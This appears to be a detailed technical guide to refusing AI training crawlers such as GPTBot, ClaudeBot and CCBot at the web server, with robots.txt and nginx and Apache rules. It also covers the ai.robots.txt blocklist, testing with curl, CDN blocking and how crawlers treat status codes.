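# Blocking AI training crawlers at the web server

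## How a web server sees a crawler and can turn it away

A web crawler is a program that automatically fetches web pages and follows their links to other pages. Search engines have used crawlers to build their indexes since the 1990s. AI companies now run them too, partly to gather text and images for training their models. A crawler that gathers this material is a training crawler. Current examples are OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes large copies of the web for others to use.

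A site operator who objects to training crawlers can ask them to stay out in a file named robots.txt, or configure the web server, the program that sends out the site's pages, to refuse any visitor that gives a training crawler's name. A crawler can ignore robots.txt and fetch the page anyway, but a server that refuses the request doesn't send the page. To refuse a crawler, the server has to identify it first, and the visitor supplies most of the information the server has about it.

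### What arrives with a page request

To get a page, the client (a browser, a crawler or any other program that fetches pages) opens a connection to the server and sends a few lines of text. Their format follows the IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules. When GPTBot fetches a page about tides from a site at example.com, the lines look roughly like this:

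```
GET /tides.html HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko); compatible; GPTBot/1.4; +...
```

The GET method requests a copy of something. The path after it identifies the page, and the protocol version follows. The other lines are headers, each with a name and a value. The Host header names the site, since one server often hosts several. The User-Agent header contains the user-agent string, in which the client gives its own name. OpenAI publishes the string that GPTBot sends. The dots at the end stand for the address of a web page about the crawler.

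An ordinary browser fills in the same header. This is Chrome on a Windows computer, from a sample log entry by GetBeast, a maker of log-analysis software, with dots in place of some details:

```
Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; ...) AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/122... Safari/537.36
```

Both strings contain Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Gecko, names that browser makers borrowed from one another so that servers would treat a new browser like an established one. The IETF discourages this practice. Only the word "GPTBot" identifies the crawler, so a blocking rule looks for that word anywhere in the string. OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, sends a complete Chrome-on-Mac string followed by its own name, so a filter that admitted everything resembling Chrome would admit it too. Version numbers are also unreliable because they change. An earlier edition of OpenAI's crawler page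 listed GPTBot as version 1.3.

The client writes every line of the request, including the method, the path and the headers in which it names itself. The server also sees the client's network address (its IP address), which it takes from the connection and uses to send the reply. A client can put any name it likes in a header, but using someone else's address is much harder because the reply would go to that address. The server's log records both the name and the address. By default, the *ngx http log module* of nginx, a widely used web server, records the address, the time, the request line, the outcome, the size of the reply, the referring page and the user-agent string. The manual for Apache, another common server, warns that log files may contain information that came straight from the client.

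The IETF standard for the User-Agent header lists its usual purposes as tracing compatibility problems, tailoring pages to the limits of a particular browser, and gathering usage statistics. The IETF did not design it to verify identity. A client should send the header, but its owner may configure it not to. A client can also spoof the header by sending a name that belongs to somebody else. Blocking by user-agent string therefore works only when the client fills in the header truthfully.

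The server's reply opens with a status code, a three-digit number whose first digit indicates its family. A 2xx code means that the server received, understood and accepted the request, and the reply normally includes a page. A 4xx code attributes the failure to the client. This family includes 403, the standard code for refusing a request that the server has understood. A 5xx code means that the server has failed or cannot fulfill the request.

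### Which crawler does what

Each large AI company runs several crawlers, and an operator who blocks the wrong one may lose readers without keeping anything out of a training set. Besides training crawlers, there are search crawlers, which build the index that an AI search product uses to answer with links. User-triggered fetchers get a page when a person asks an AI assistant something that requires it. Mixed-purpose crawlers copy pages for both a search index and AI training or AI answers.

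| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Googlebot (mixed-purpose) |
| Search | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | Googlebot (mixed-purpose) |
| Fetching for a user | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Google-Agent |

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a study of crawler controls from two American universities, uses a similar scheme, which separates crawlers for training data, for assistants and for AI search. Cloudflare, a content delivery network (CDN, a service that answers requests on a site's behalf and can filter them first), divides crawlers in much the same way. Its *Bot reference* lists GPTBot and ClaudeBot under "AI Crawler", the two companies' search bots under "AI Search" and their fetchers under "AI Assistant".

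Googlebot keeps Google's search results up to date, and Google reserves the right to reuse the data it collects, to spare sites repeat visits. An operator who does not want pages to help train Google's Gemini models can disallow Google-Extended in robots.txt, and Google promises that this will not affect the site's place in search. But Google-Extended is only a control token for robots.txt. Liu and colleagues point out that no crawler sends that name to servers, so a server rule that blocks it has no effect. At the server, the operator can only block Googlebot entirely or let it in.

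OpenAI and Anthropic let sites block their training crawlers separately from their other bots. OpenAI excludes sites that opt out of OAI-SearchBot from ChatGPT's search answers, though they can still appear as plain navigational links. Anthropic warns that blocking Claude-SearchBot or Claude-User may make a site less visible to people searching with Claude. A site owner who objects only to training would block GPTBot and ClaudeBot and allow the other bots.

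The companies differ most on whether user-triggered fetchers should follow robots.txt. Anthropic commits to honouring the file with all three of its bots, including Claude-User. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person started the visit. Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore" the file for the same reason. An operator who wants to keep out ChatGPT-User or Google's fetchers has to refuse them at the server.

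### Asking: robots.txt

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, first defined the robots.txt convention in 1994. The IETF later turned it into a formal standard, RFC 9309, which Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, set out in full. The operator places a plain text file at the root of the site, and a well-behaved crawler reads it before fetching anything else. Four lines are enough for a useful one:

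```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The lines form two groups. In the first, the operator asks GPTBot to stay away from the whole site by disallowing the slash that begins every path. In the second, marked with an asterisk, the operator asks all crawlers not named in the file to keep out of one folder. A crawler looks for its own name, ignoring case, and uses the asterisk group only if it finds no match. If there is no asterisk group either, the crawler may go anywhere. If two rules in a group match the same page, the rule with the longer path applies, so an operator can close a whole site and still open one folder with an "Allow" line.

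The crawler name used in robots.txt should also appear in the user-agent string that the crawler sends, so "GPTBot" works both in robots.txt and in a server rule. A change to robots.txt can take effect more slowly than a server rule, because a crawler may keep its copy of the file for up to a day. OpenAI tells operators to expect about 24 hours before its search results reflect a change.

The server does not consult robots.txt when it handles other requests. If GPTBot requested the page about tides despite the first two lines, the server would send it with a 2xx code, as it would to any other client. In the standard, Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, and that "These rules are not a form of access authorization." They tell operators who need real control to use a proper security measure such as password authentication, and they point out that listing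 a folder in robots.txt makes its existence public.

Still, asking crawlers to stay away through robots.txt takes little effort, and the big companies say they comply. *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, specification.website's guide for site builders, puts adoption of such rules at about 13 percent of 668,523 websites in a September 2026 sample.

### Refusing: active blocking

Active blocking means refusing or diverting a request at the server or at a service in front of it. Liu and colleagues divide it into detection and reaction. Detection can be a simple rule about a user-agent string or network address, or a more elaborate method such as browser fingerprinting, which tests whether a visitor that identifies itself as Chrome behaves like Chrome. After detecting a crawler, the site can return an error such as 403, show a puzzle meant for humans, or serve made-up text in place of the page.

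A site can refuse a crawler in three places. The innermost is the application, the software that assembles the pages, such as a blogging system with a blocking plug-in. It is often the easiest for a site's owner to reach, but a request that gets there has already passed through everything else and used some of the machine's capacity. The next is the web server, where a few lines of configuration can refuse a crawler before the application starts work. The outermost is the CDN, which receives the request on a separate connection and need not pass it on, so a crawler refused there uses none of the capacity of the site's own machine. A CDN may also include a web application firewall, which examines a visitor's behavior as well as its headers.

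Helen Pollitt's *Should I Block AI Crawlers At Robots.txt Or Server Level?*, in Search Engine Journal, compares robots.txt to a no-trespassing sign in front of an open gate and blocking to a padlock on the gate. Pollitt recommends blocking at the firewall first, then at the CDN, and at the web server only as a last resort. Her main reservation is upkeep, because few people in an organisation are allowed to change these systems. Each change therefore tends to need a developer, whereas the staff who look after search rankings can often edit robots.txt themselves. She also concedes that a sufficiently advanced bot may get past every layer, so the padlock comparison somewhat overstates the protection from a rule that checks only a crawler's name.

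Anthropic advises against blocking its network addresses as a way of opting out, because a blocked crawler cannot read robots.txt either. In the company's view, the block may therefore not guarantee a lasting opt-out. The advice suits Anthropic, which would rather have operators ask its crawlers to stay away than block them, but the technical point is fair and affects how an operator should word a refusal.

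Both robots.txt and active blocking are self-help opt-outs, measures an operator takes alone, without a contract, a regulator or a court, to keep pages out of AI training. Others include the "noai" tag, which can be added to a page's code to ask that nobody train on it. Liu and colleagues found the tag on just 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024.

### What a successful opt-out needs

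To keep a page out of a model, the server has to recognise the crawler and refuse its request. This works only if no other copy of the page reaches the company that trains the model.

An operator can recognize a crawler by the name in its user-agent string, and can check that name against the request's network address if the company publishes its addresses. OpenAI publishes them for each of its crawlers. Google also lets operators check the hostname registered for the address. Liu and colleagues surveyed 21 names that belonged to actual crawlers and found published addresses for 9. ClaudeBot was among the other 12, but Anthropic has since published a list. A crawler that gives no name and comes from an unfamiliar address looks like any other visitor.

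Active blocking is good at refusing requests. A server rule lets the site's owner decide whether to send a page, whereas robots.txt leaves that decision to the crawler's owner.

A web server cannot control copies of its pages held elsewhere. Some companies train on pages collected by a third party such as Common Crawl, so a site that blocks GPTBot but admits CCBot may still have its pages used for training. Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove earlier copies. Anthropic treats a restriction on ClaudeBot as covering a site's future material, and specification.website warns operators that a "Disallow" line does not delete what has already been collected. Liu and colleagues note that pages a fetcher brings into a chat could also be used for training later if the company trains on its users' conversations.

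OpenAI writes that if a site has allowed both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, it may use one crawl for both search and training. If an operator refuses GPTBot at the server but never mentions it in robots.txt, that file, read literally, allows both crawlers, and the copy that OAI-SearchBot takes for search could also be used for training. OpenAI does not spell out how it treats this case, but two lines disallowing GPTBot in robots.txt would make the refusal explicit there, as long as OpenAI's crawlers can still read the file.

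## Refusing crawlers by name: the ai.robots.txt blocklist

To refuse AI crawlers at the server, an operator needs a list of their names and a rule that checks every request against it. The ai.robots.txt project, started in 2024 and maintained by volunteers on GitHub, provides both. Its files include a robots.txt and ready-made blocking rules for nginx, Apache, Caddy and HAProxy.

### How names get onto the list

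Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a crawler by adding its name and some details to a file, robots.json, and submitting the change as a pull request, which the maintainers can accept or turn down. A script then generates robots.txt and the server rules from robots.json, so they all contain the same names. Many entries come from Dark Visitors, a catalogue of web crawlers. Others come from individual tips. In ai.robots.txt's *Releases* notes, the maintainers thank Brian at Skewray Research for pointing out two obscure crawlers.

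The maintainers also correct earlier choices. In version 1.20 they allowed facebookexternalhit, which Facebook uses to build the preview of a shared link. In version 1.23 they added SemrushBot, which belongs to a marketing software company, and two versions later they replaced it with SemrushBot-OCOB and SemrushBot-SWA, the names of the company's AI tools. Version 1.21 was supposed to add cohere-training-data-crawler, but a bug kept the name out of robots.txt until the next release.

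The number of names changes from release to release, and an operator can find the current figure by counting the "User-agent" lines in the project's robots.txt. For *Is Misinformation More Open?*, a study of news sites, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) merged ai.robots.txt with three other sources, checked the result by hand and counted 63 AI user agents. According to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler List Q3 2026* (2026), Cloudflare's directory listed 95 AI bots by 1 October 2026, but only 67 of them sent a user-agent string that identified them, so a list of names cannot catch the other 28.

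Few people help maintain the ai.robots.txt blocklist. SourcePulse's page on the project shows that 3,809 GitHub users have bookmarked it, but contributors submitted only one pull request in 30 days.

The list covers AI crawlers of every type, so an operator who installs all of it refuses search crawlers and user-triggered fetchers along with training crawlers. HyperI (2026), a software publisher, cut the list down to training crawlers for its own robots.txt. An operator who objects only to training would need to make the same cut in the server rules.

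Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, now distributes the list as ordinary software packages. Daniel Baumann, a Debian developer, uploaded the first one, for Apache, in July 2025. In March 2026 he added HAProxy and nginx, the latter from a patch by Jérémy Lal, according to Debian's upload record *ai.robots.txt 1.45+20260307+dfsg-2* (2026). After installing the nginx package, an operator adds one line to the server's configuration and reloads it:

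```
include snippets/block-ai-bots.conf;
```

New names then arrive with the system's other updates, though with some delay. According to Debian's *ai.robots.txt* tracker page, Baumann uploaded version 1.50 on 18 August 2026, and it moved from the "unstable" branch to "testing" five days later. The page listed the packages only in those two branches, where Debian prepares its next release. Anyone running a server on the stable release would have to take the files from GitHub and update them by hand.

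### The rule in nginx

A short rule of the same kind, with three names in place of the full list, looks like this:

```
map $http_user_agent $ai_bot {
    default      0;
    ~*GPTBot     1;
    ~*ClaudeBot  1;
    ~*CCBot      1;
}
map $uri $refuse {
    default      $ai_bot;
    /robots.txt  0;
}
server {
    server_name example.com;
    root /var/www/html;
    if ($refuse) { return 403; }
}
```

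A map in nginx is a lookup table. The opening line looks up the request's user-agent string and stores the result in a variable, `$ai_bot`. The result is 1 if any of the next three lines matches and 0 otherwise. In those lines, the tilde introduces a search pattern and the asterisk makes the search case-insensitive.

nginx looks for the pattern anywhere in the string. `~*GPTBot` therefore matches the long string that OpenAI publishes, with "GPTBot/1.4" near its end, and it would also match "gptbot/2.0". Without the tilde, nginx would compare the whole string with the word "GPTBot" and the real crawler would get through. A rule that includes the version number can fail in the same way after an update, as SEO Day's *OpenAI crawlers* warns.

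The second map copies the result into `$refuse` for every path except /robots.txt, where `$refuse` is always 0 because a crawler that gets a 403 for robots.txt may treat the site as unrestricted.

In the server block, which describes the site, nginx checks `$refuse` and returns a 403 if the value is 1. The check applies to every page because it is directly inside that block. Some published rules cover less than they seem meant to. The "complete" nginx example in the guide *Protecting Against AI Load and AI Crawlers* puts the check in a section that begins `location = /`. The equals sign limits that section to the home page, so GPTBot could still fetch /tides.html. An operator can also limit a rule on purpose. An example in GetPageSpeed's *nginx block ai crawlers* refuses AI crawlers under /premium/ and admits them under /about/.

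The maps have to go outside the server block. Another example in *Protecting Against AI Load and AI Crawlers* puts a map in a separate file and then includes that file inside the server block, which nginx rejects. Running `sudo nginx -t` before reloading the server catches such errors.

### The rule in Apache

Apache's equivalent uses its rewrite module, which can change or refuse a request:

```
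RewriteEngine On
RewriteCond %{REQUEST_URI} !=/robots.txt
RewriteCond %{HTTP_USER_AGENT} (GPTBot|ClaudeBot|CCBot) [NC]
RewriteRule ^ - [F]
```

The first line switches the module on. Each RewriteCond line sets a condition for the rule that follows. The path must differ from /robots.txt, and the user-agent string must contain one of the three names separated by vertical bars. NC ("no case") makes the match ignore case, as the asterisk does in nginx. In the last line, `^` matches any path, the hyphen leaves the path unchanged, and the F flag ("forbidden") makes Apache answer with a 403. Many guides write `[F,L]`, but the L is redundant because F already ends rule processing.

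Apache applies a rule only if all its conditions hold, so a blocklist that spreads crawler names over several RewriteCond lines needs the OR flag to join them, as in Ultra Web Hosting's *Allowing or Denying AI Bot Browsing of your Website*. Without the flag, a rule listing GPTBot and CCBot would apply only to a client whose user-agent string contained both names.

These lines can go in the server's main configuration or in .htaccess, a settings file in the site's own folder. Customers of shared hosting can usually edit only .htaccess. This option is slower because Apache rereads the file as requests come in, and the ai.robots.txt maintainers note that faster methods exist. In *ai.robots.txt for apache2*, Baumann (2026) prefers the main configuration and offers .htaccess to people who cannot change it.

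Apache can also refuse crawlers through its permission system, with a rule that admits everyone except the listed bots. Debian's first package worked roughly like that. Two days after the first upload, Baumann (2025) recorded in *unstable changelog* that he had reversed the logic so that the rule blocked AI bots "instead of allowing everything else". The change let the rule work alongside a site's other permission settings. A rule that admits everyone else can conflict with those settings, for example on a folder the operator has closed to the public.

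### Testing the rule

The command-line program curl can fetch a page under any name, so an operator can test the rule without waiting for a crawler:

```
curl -s -o /dev/null -w "%{http_code}\n" -A "GPTBot/1.4" http://example.com/tides.html
```

The `-A` option sets the user-agent string. The options before it discard the page and print only the status code, which should be 403. The same command should print 200 for /robots.txt, and also for the page about tides when the name after `-A` is "Mozilla/5.0". The server's log should then contain a line like this one:

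```
203.0.113.7 - - [04/Dec/2026:10:15:32 +0000] "GET /tides.html HTTP/1.1" 403 146 "-" "GPTBot/1.4"
```

The address at the start belongs to the operator's own computer. The 403 is the status code, and the 146 is the size of the reply in bytes. The reply is small because nginx sent a short error message instead of the page.

The curl test shows only that the rule works for one name. The operator has to search the log to find out which crawlers visit. *AI Crawlers Rate Limiting & Honeypots* (Zejnilagic Trumic, 2026) gives a command that picks out the lines containing GPTBot, anthropic-ai or Bytespider and lists the ten addresses that appear most often. If the log shows a 200 response to a listed crawler for any page other than robots.txt, the rule has a gap.

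### Where matching goes wrong

Between August and October 2026, Cloudflare added eight AI bots to its directory, including Reflectionbot, a training crawler from Reflection AI. The short nginx rule above does not contain that name, so a request from Reflectionbot would get the default value of 0 and the server would send the page. TechnologyChecker notes that three of the eight bots send no user-agent string, so adding names to the rule would not stop them.

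Old lists also miss crawlers that have been around for some time. *Protecting Against AI Load and AI Crawlers* blocks Anthropic's Claude-Web and, in its nginx rules, anthropic-ai. Both names are retired, according to No Hacks, a site about AI and the web. None of the guide's rules includes ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, and "Claude-Web" does not match it. A server using these rules would therefore still admit ClaudeBot.

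The same guide's nginx rules are too broad for a site owner who wants to keep out only AI training crawlers. One example blocks bingbot and another blocks duckduckbot, which crawl for the search engines Bing and DuckDuckGo, so the site could lose visitors from both.

Short fragments cause the same problem less visibly. Perishable Press says its *Ultimate AI Block List* covers more than 700 AI bots and user agents. The list includes the fragment "ai-", which also matches OAI-SearchBot in a rule that ignores case. An operator may want to admit that crawler so that the site appears in ChatGPT's search answers.

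An unescaped dot can also make a pattern too broad. A companion page, Perishable Press' *ai bots wild card blocked*, explains that ".ai" covers names such as Copy.ai and Meta.AI. But in an nginx or Apache pattern, an unescaped dot matches any character, so `.ai` would also match an email program with "Mail" in its name. Writing `\.ai` restricts the match to a literal dot followed by "ai".

Some of these matches are deliberate. Zejnilagic Trumic uses the pattern "bot|crawl|spider", along with several AI names, to limit crawlers to 30 requests a minute. Googlebot matches the pattern but could usually work within the limit. If an operator copied the pattern into a rule that returned 403, Google could no longer crawl the site.

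Google-Extended is a control token that no client sends, so a server rule for it has no effect. The same is true of Apple's Applebot-Extended, according to Momentic's *AI user agents, bots and crawlers to watch (October 2026 update)*, which draws on the companies' documentation.

Many published server rules include Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended, although neither appears as a user agent in requests. Ethan Marcotte, a web designer, included both in an early Apache rule in *blockin bots* (2024), and Ultra Web Hosting still does. The rule in WebHostingM's *AI-related crawlers abusing web servers* matches Google-Extended, along with "Googlebot-Extended" and "Bard-Extended", which are not in Google's documentation. GetPageSpeed correctly explains that Google-Extended never appears in a request, but lists Applebot-Extended as a crawler. The ai.robots.txt project has had Google-Extended on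 its list since the early days. The token belongs in the project's robots.txt, but the script also copies it into the server rules.

adminbolt's *AI Bot Blocking*, the manual for a hosting control panel, defends the practice on the ground that some operators also send the tokens as user agents. It names none, and Google's and Apple's own documentation contradicts the claim for their crawlers. An impostor could send "Google-Extended", of course, but refusing impostors does nothing to keep pages out of Google's models.

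The extra entry does no technical harm, but an operator who sees it in the server rule may assume that it covers training at Google and leave it out of robots.txt, the one place where it works. Shortening the entry until it matches something would be worse, because "Applebot" and "Google" match the crawlers that Apple and Google use for search.

### Blocklist or allowlist

With a blocklist, the server admits every client that the operator has not named. An allowlist reverses the default for bots, so that the server refuses any bot the operator has not approved. In nginx, a different version of the first map is enough:

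```
map $http_user_agent $ai_bot {
    default                0;
    ~*(Googlebot|Bingbot)  0;
    ~*(bot|crawl|spider)   1;
}
```

nginx tries the patterns from top to bottom and stops at the first match. Googlebot and Bingbot get a 0 before nginx reaches the broad pattern, and every other client with "bot", "crawl" or "spider" in its string gets a 1. This map would have refused Reflectionbot on its first visit, before anyone had heard of it.

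An allowlist also takes less space. One collection of *robots.txt* files for small personal sites includes a blocklist of about 24 kilobytes and an allowlist of about 1.3 kilobytes. The allowlist admits only three small search engines: Wiby, Marginalia Search and Mwmbl. Crawlers can ignore these files, but the difference in length would be similar for server rules.

The drawback is that the operator has to think of every useful bot in advance. The map above would refuse UptimeRobot, which warns site owners when their site is down, and the bots that build link previews for chat programs. It would also refuse some people using older browsers on Cubot phones, because those browsers include the brand's name, which ends in "bot", in their user-agent string. New search engines cannot index a site until its owner has heard of them. In the forum thread *fun with robots.txt*, one site owner deals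 with this by asking the operators of new crawlers to apply by email.

The map also misses some unapproved crawlers, because this kind of allowlist still depends on bots identifying themselves as bots. A client that identified itself only as GrokAgent, another of the new names in Cloudflare's directory, would not match any of the three fragments.

Blocklists seem to be more common than allowlists on large sites. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from popular sites under different names, using the same software and network address each time. The sites refused AI bots 18 to 28 percent of the time, depending on the name, but refused an invented "researchbot" only 5.7 percent of the time. If most of the sites that refused AI bots had used allowlists, they would have refused the invented bot about as often.

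For an owner who wants a site to be found, a blocklist limited to training crawlers is usually safer than an allowlist, because missing a training crawler does less harm than accidentally blocking a search engine. An allowlist suits an owner who cares more about keeping pages away from crawlers than about being discovered.

### On the server or at the CDN

A name rule on the operator's own server (the "origin", in CDN terms) is free and leaves every decision to the operator. Each refusal also takes the server little work, since it sends only a few hundred bytes. But the server still has to accept the connection and read the request, and with enough crawlers even that can become a heavy load.

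Some site owners cannot install such a rule. On the forum of Opalstack, a hosting company, the user sinkdevelopers asked how to add an nginx blocklist to an app that the company managed. The answer was that customers could not modify the nginx configuration for those apps, and that robots.txt would work "if you trust the crawlers" to respect it.

A CDN refuses crawlers so that the origin server doesn't have to, and it maintains the blocklist. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) announced in July that all customers could set separate rules for search, agent and training crawlers. However, the site's traffic then passes through another company's machines, and the operator has to accept how that company categorizes crawlers. For example, Layershift's *Which AI Bots Should You Allow on Your Website?* warns that blocking the training category at Cloudflare also blocks Googlebot, because it is a mixed-purpose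 crawler.

A CDN can also verify a bot's identity. The programmer Flavio Copes writes in *robots.txt in the age of AI crawlers* that Cloudflare blocks bots by their verified identity rather than by the name in the user-agent string. The nginx and Apache rules above check only the name, so they treat a real GPTBot and a curl command with the same name alike.

This difference affects testing. Chen and colleagues took pages that were blocked when they imitated Claude-User and requested them again through Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses the same name from one of the company's published addresses. The fetcher received 77 percent of them. On a site behind a CDN, a 403 in response to curl may therefore mean only that the CDN has detected a fake crawler, and the real one may still get in. The operator needs to check the CDN's log for requests from the verified bot.

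A CDN can block most crawlers, while a name rule at the origin catches any that bypass the CDN by connecting directly to the server's address.

### Is a name filter enough?

In the notes to the nginx package, *ai.robots.txt for nginx*, Baumann (2026) writes that blocking by user agent is often "currently still enough" for smaller sites. He calls robots.txt "almost useless these days" because it affects only crawlers that respect it. For sites that need stronger protection, he points to Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it gets the page, and iocaine, which feeds crawlers endless generated nonsense.

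Others expect less from blocking crawlers by name. *Protecting Against AI Load and AI Crawlers* ranks user-agent blocking as the least effective of its methods, since a crawler's owner can easily change the string. Marcotte considers it only marginally better than robots.txt. None of the three sources offers measurements, and how well the filter works depends partly on its purpose. Baumann seems to be thinking mainly of load, since his notes open with the share of web traffic that comes from bots. A filter that stops the ten busiest crawlers may solve that problem completely. But a filter meant to keep an essay out of a training set fails if a single crawler reaches the essay.

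Operators can test the claim about load on their own sites by comparing the logs from the weeks before and after they add the rule. If the named crawlers caused most of the traffic, the number of full pages sent should fall sharply. A hidden link helps find crawlers that the rule missed. Zejnilagic Trumic describes one that is invisible in a browser but that a program reading the page's code can follow. A client that identifies itself as Chrome and requests the hidden address is probably a crawler using a false name. If a site gets only a few such visits a month, Baumann's advice holds for that site.

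Testing whether pages still reach AI products is harder, because the server's log doesn't record what happens to a page after it is sent. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced pages by putting unique strings on them and looking for those strings in chatbots' answers, which showed which visitor had collected each page. Some of the chatbots got their pages through clients with generic user-agent strings, which no list of crawler names would have caught.

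## Choosing the refusal: a 403 on robots.txt and other status codes

If a server answers GPTBot with a 403 on every path, it also blocks /robots.txt. Under RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, a crawler that gets a 403 for that file may treat the whole site as open to crawling. The server rules in the previous section therefore exempt robots.txt. For ordinary pages, the status code matters less because the crawler usually gets no page either way, but it can still affect whether the crawler comes back and what a search engine does with the URL.

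### A 403 on robots.txt

RFC 9309 distinguishes two ways a request for robots.txt can fail. If the server returns a 400-level code, the file is "unavailable" and "the crawler MAY access any resources on the server". If the server returns a 500-level code or the connection fails, the file is "unreachable" and "the crawler MUST assume complete disallow".

The distinction makes sense for the most common 4xx answer, a 404 from a site that never had a robots.txt, since that site has set no rules. After a 5xx answer, the site may well have rules that the crawler cannot see. Google's Gary Illyes, who co-wrote the standard, defends not crawling in that case in Search Engine Roundtable's *500/503 HTTP Status Code On Robots.txt Can Remove Your Site From Google*, saying it would be "way more hurtful to crawl as if everything was allowed". But the standard groups a 403 with a 404, even though a server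 that sends a 403 is refusing the request.

Suppose the robots.txt at example.com has disallowed GPTBot for years, and the operator now adds a server rule that returns a 403 to every GPTBot request, including those for robots.txt. GPTBot may rely on its saved copy of the file for up to a day. When it requests a fresh copy, it gets the 403, and the standard then allows it to request any page, even though the file still contains the old disallow lines. If it requests /tides.html, it gets another 403, so it can't fetch the page as long as the server rule works.

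Returning a 403 for robots.txt still has drawbacks. A crawler that obeys the file would make about one small request a day, for robots.txt itself, if it could read the "Disallow" line. When it can't, it may request thousands of pages and be refused each time. Any gap in the server rule also becomes more serious. For example, a CDN that stores copies of the site's pages may send one to GPTBot without passing the request to the server that has the rule. If robots.txt had been readable, a crawler that obeys it would not have requested the page.

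If the server sent a 503 on every path instead, a crawler following the standard would have to stay out entirely, though this protection can expire. After a "reasonably long period" (Koster and colleagues suggest 30 days), the crawler may either treat robots.txt as unavailable, which again means no restrictions, or keep using an old copy.

In nginx, `return 444` closes the connection without sending anything, and the number appears only in the server's own log. The crawler gets a network error, so under the standard it must stay out, just as it would after a 503. Someone reading the log could easily conclude that the crawler is allowed in, because 444 looks like a 4xx code. Google also counts "reset or interrupted connections" as server errors when it requests robots.txt. If there is a CDN in front of nginx, the connection that breaks is the one to the CDN, and the crawler gets whatever response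 the CDN sends in that case.

Two other mistakes can have the same effect as a 403. One is to redirect a crawler from every path to a notice about AI training. If the notice is redirected too, the crawler enters a loop, and after more than five redirects it may treat robots.txt as unavailable. The other is to return an ordinary web page with a 200 status in place of robots.txt, which gives the crawler no rules to follow.

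The fix is to exempt /robots.txt from every rule that refuses crawlers, including those in the CDN and firewall, and to keep the "Disallow" lines in the file. Crawlers can still read robots.txt when it disallows the whole site, because the standard always allows access to that file. Anthropic asks operators to add their rules on every subdomain they want to opt out, so the curl test from the previous section should cover each one. OpenAI may add a "robots.txt" marker to GPTBot's user-agent string when fetching the file, which can identify those requests in logs that leave out paths.

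Exempting robots.txt from the block helps only if the file contains the right rules. In their October 2026 comparison of what sites send to browsers and AI bots, Chen and colleagues found that 88 percent of refusals of user-triggered fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow them, so a crawler could read the file without learning that the site would refuse it.

### How often sites refuse the file

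Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, requested robots.txt from a random sample of 600 startup websites on 7 October 2026. Of these, 496 answered successfully, though 11 of them sent an ordinary web page instead of the file. Another 73 returned a 4xx status, including seven (1.2 percent of the sample) that returned 401, 403 or 429. A further 11 sites were unreachable because of a server error, a timeout or a failed connection.

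The seven sites may have had a firewall that refused the researchers' program. The figure probably understates how often AI crawlers have this problem, because the program identified itself by its own name rather than a crawler's. A site that refuses only GPTBot would have sent the program robots.txt as usual. The sample also included startups, which want customers to find them, but no news publishers, which have more reason to refuse AI crawlers.

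### How the companies treat errors on robots.txt

Taken literally, RFC 9309 lets a crawler fetch everything if an overloaded server answers a request for robots.txt with a 429, the code for "too many requests". Google's page on status codes makes an exception for 429 and counts it as a server error. Google treats every other 4xx answer as a missing file. A comment in a forum thread started by bobbiechen, *Fix your robots.txt or your site disappears from Google*, quotes the company on those codes: "Google assumes that there are no crawl restrictions."

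Google is less cautious than the standard when a server error lasts. According to its Search Console help, Google stops crawling for the first 12 hours after it fails to fetch an existing robots.txt, then uses the last good version for the next 30 days. If that version allowed Googlebot, a 503 on robots.txt keeps it out for only those 12 hours. The standard partly allows this, since it lets crawlers use a saved copy for longer than a day when the file is unreachable.

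Illyes has given two accounts of what happens if the error continues. In one, Google removes the site from search results if robots.txt keeps returning a 500 or 503, even if Googlebot can reach every other page. In the other, also reported by Search Engine Roundtable, a site whose home page still works may stay in the results in a "limbo state". He said he did not remember exactly which pages Google checks. An operator who cares about search should not rely on either account.

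OpenAI and Anthropic do not say on their crawler pages what GPTBot or ClaudeBot does after a 403 or 429 on robots.txt. OpenAI's closest guidance is for advertisers and covers its advertising and search crawlers. There, OpenAI says that crawling stops immediately if robots.txt disallows access, and that a 403 often comes from bot protection that has blocked a crawler by mistake. It tells advertisers who suspect rate limiting to look for 429s in their logs, but does not say whether the crawler waits after receiving one.

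Anthropic advises against blocking its network addresses, and under the standard, doing so could cause an opt-out to lapse. If a firewall silently drops ClaudeBot's requests, they time out and robots.txt is unreachable. ClaudeBot should then stay away, but after about 30 days the standard would let it treat the site as unrestricted. Anthropic does not say whether ClaudeBot works this way.

### Status codes for ordinary pages

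Once crawlers can read robots.txt, the operator can choose how to refuse requests for everything else. The table gives the usual meaning of each response under web standards. An honest crawler is one that acts on that meaning.

| Answer | Meaning to an honest crawler | Is a retry invited? | Cost to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | The page requires a login | Yes, with credentials | A short reply |
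| 402 | The page requires payment | Yes, with payment | A short reply and a billing system |
| 403 | The server understands the request and refuses it | No | A short reply |
| 404 | The server has no such page, or will not admit to having it | No, though the page may appear later | A short reply |
| 410 | The page is gone, probably for good | No | A short reply |
| 429 | The client has sent too many requests | Yes, after a pause | A short reply and a running count of requests |
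| 444 (nginx) | The connection failed for an unknown reason | Unclear; many programs retry | No reply, but possibly more attempts |
| 503 | The server is temporarily unable to answer | Yes, later | A short reply, then more requests |
| 200 with a decoy | This is the page | No need, but its links invite more requests | A full page each time |

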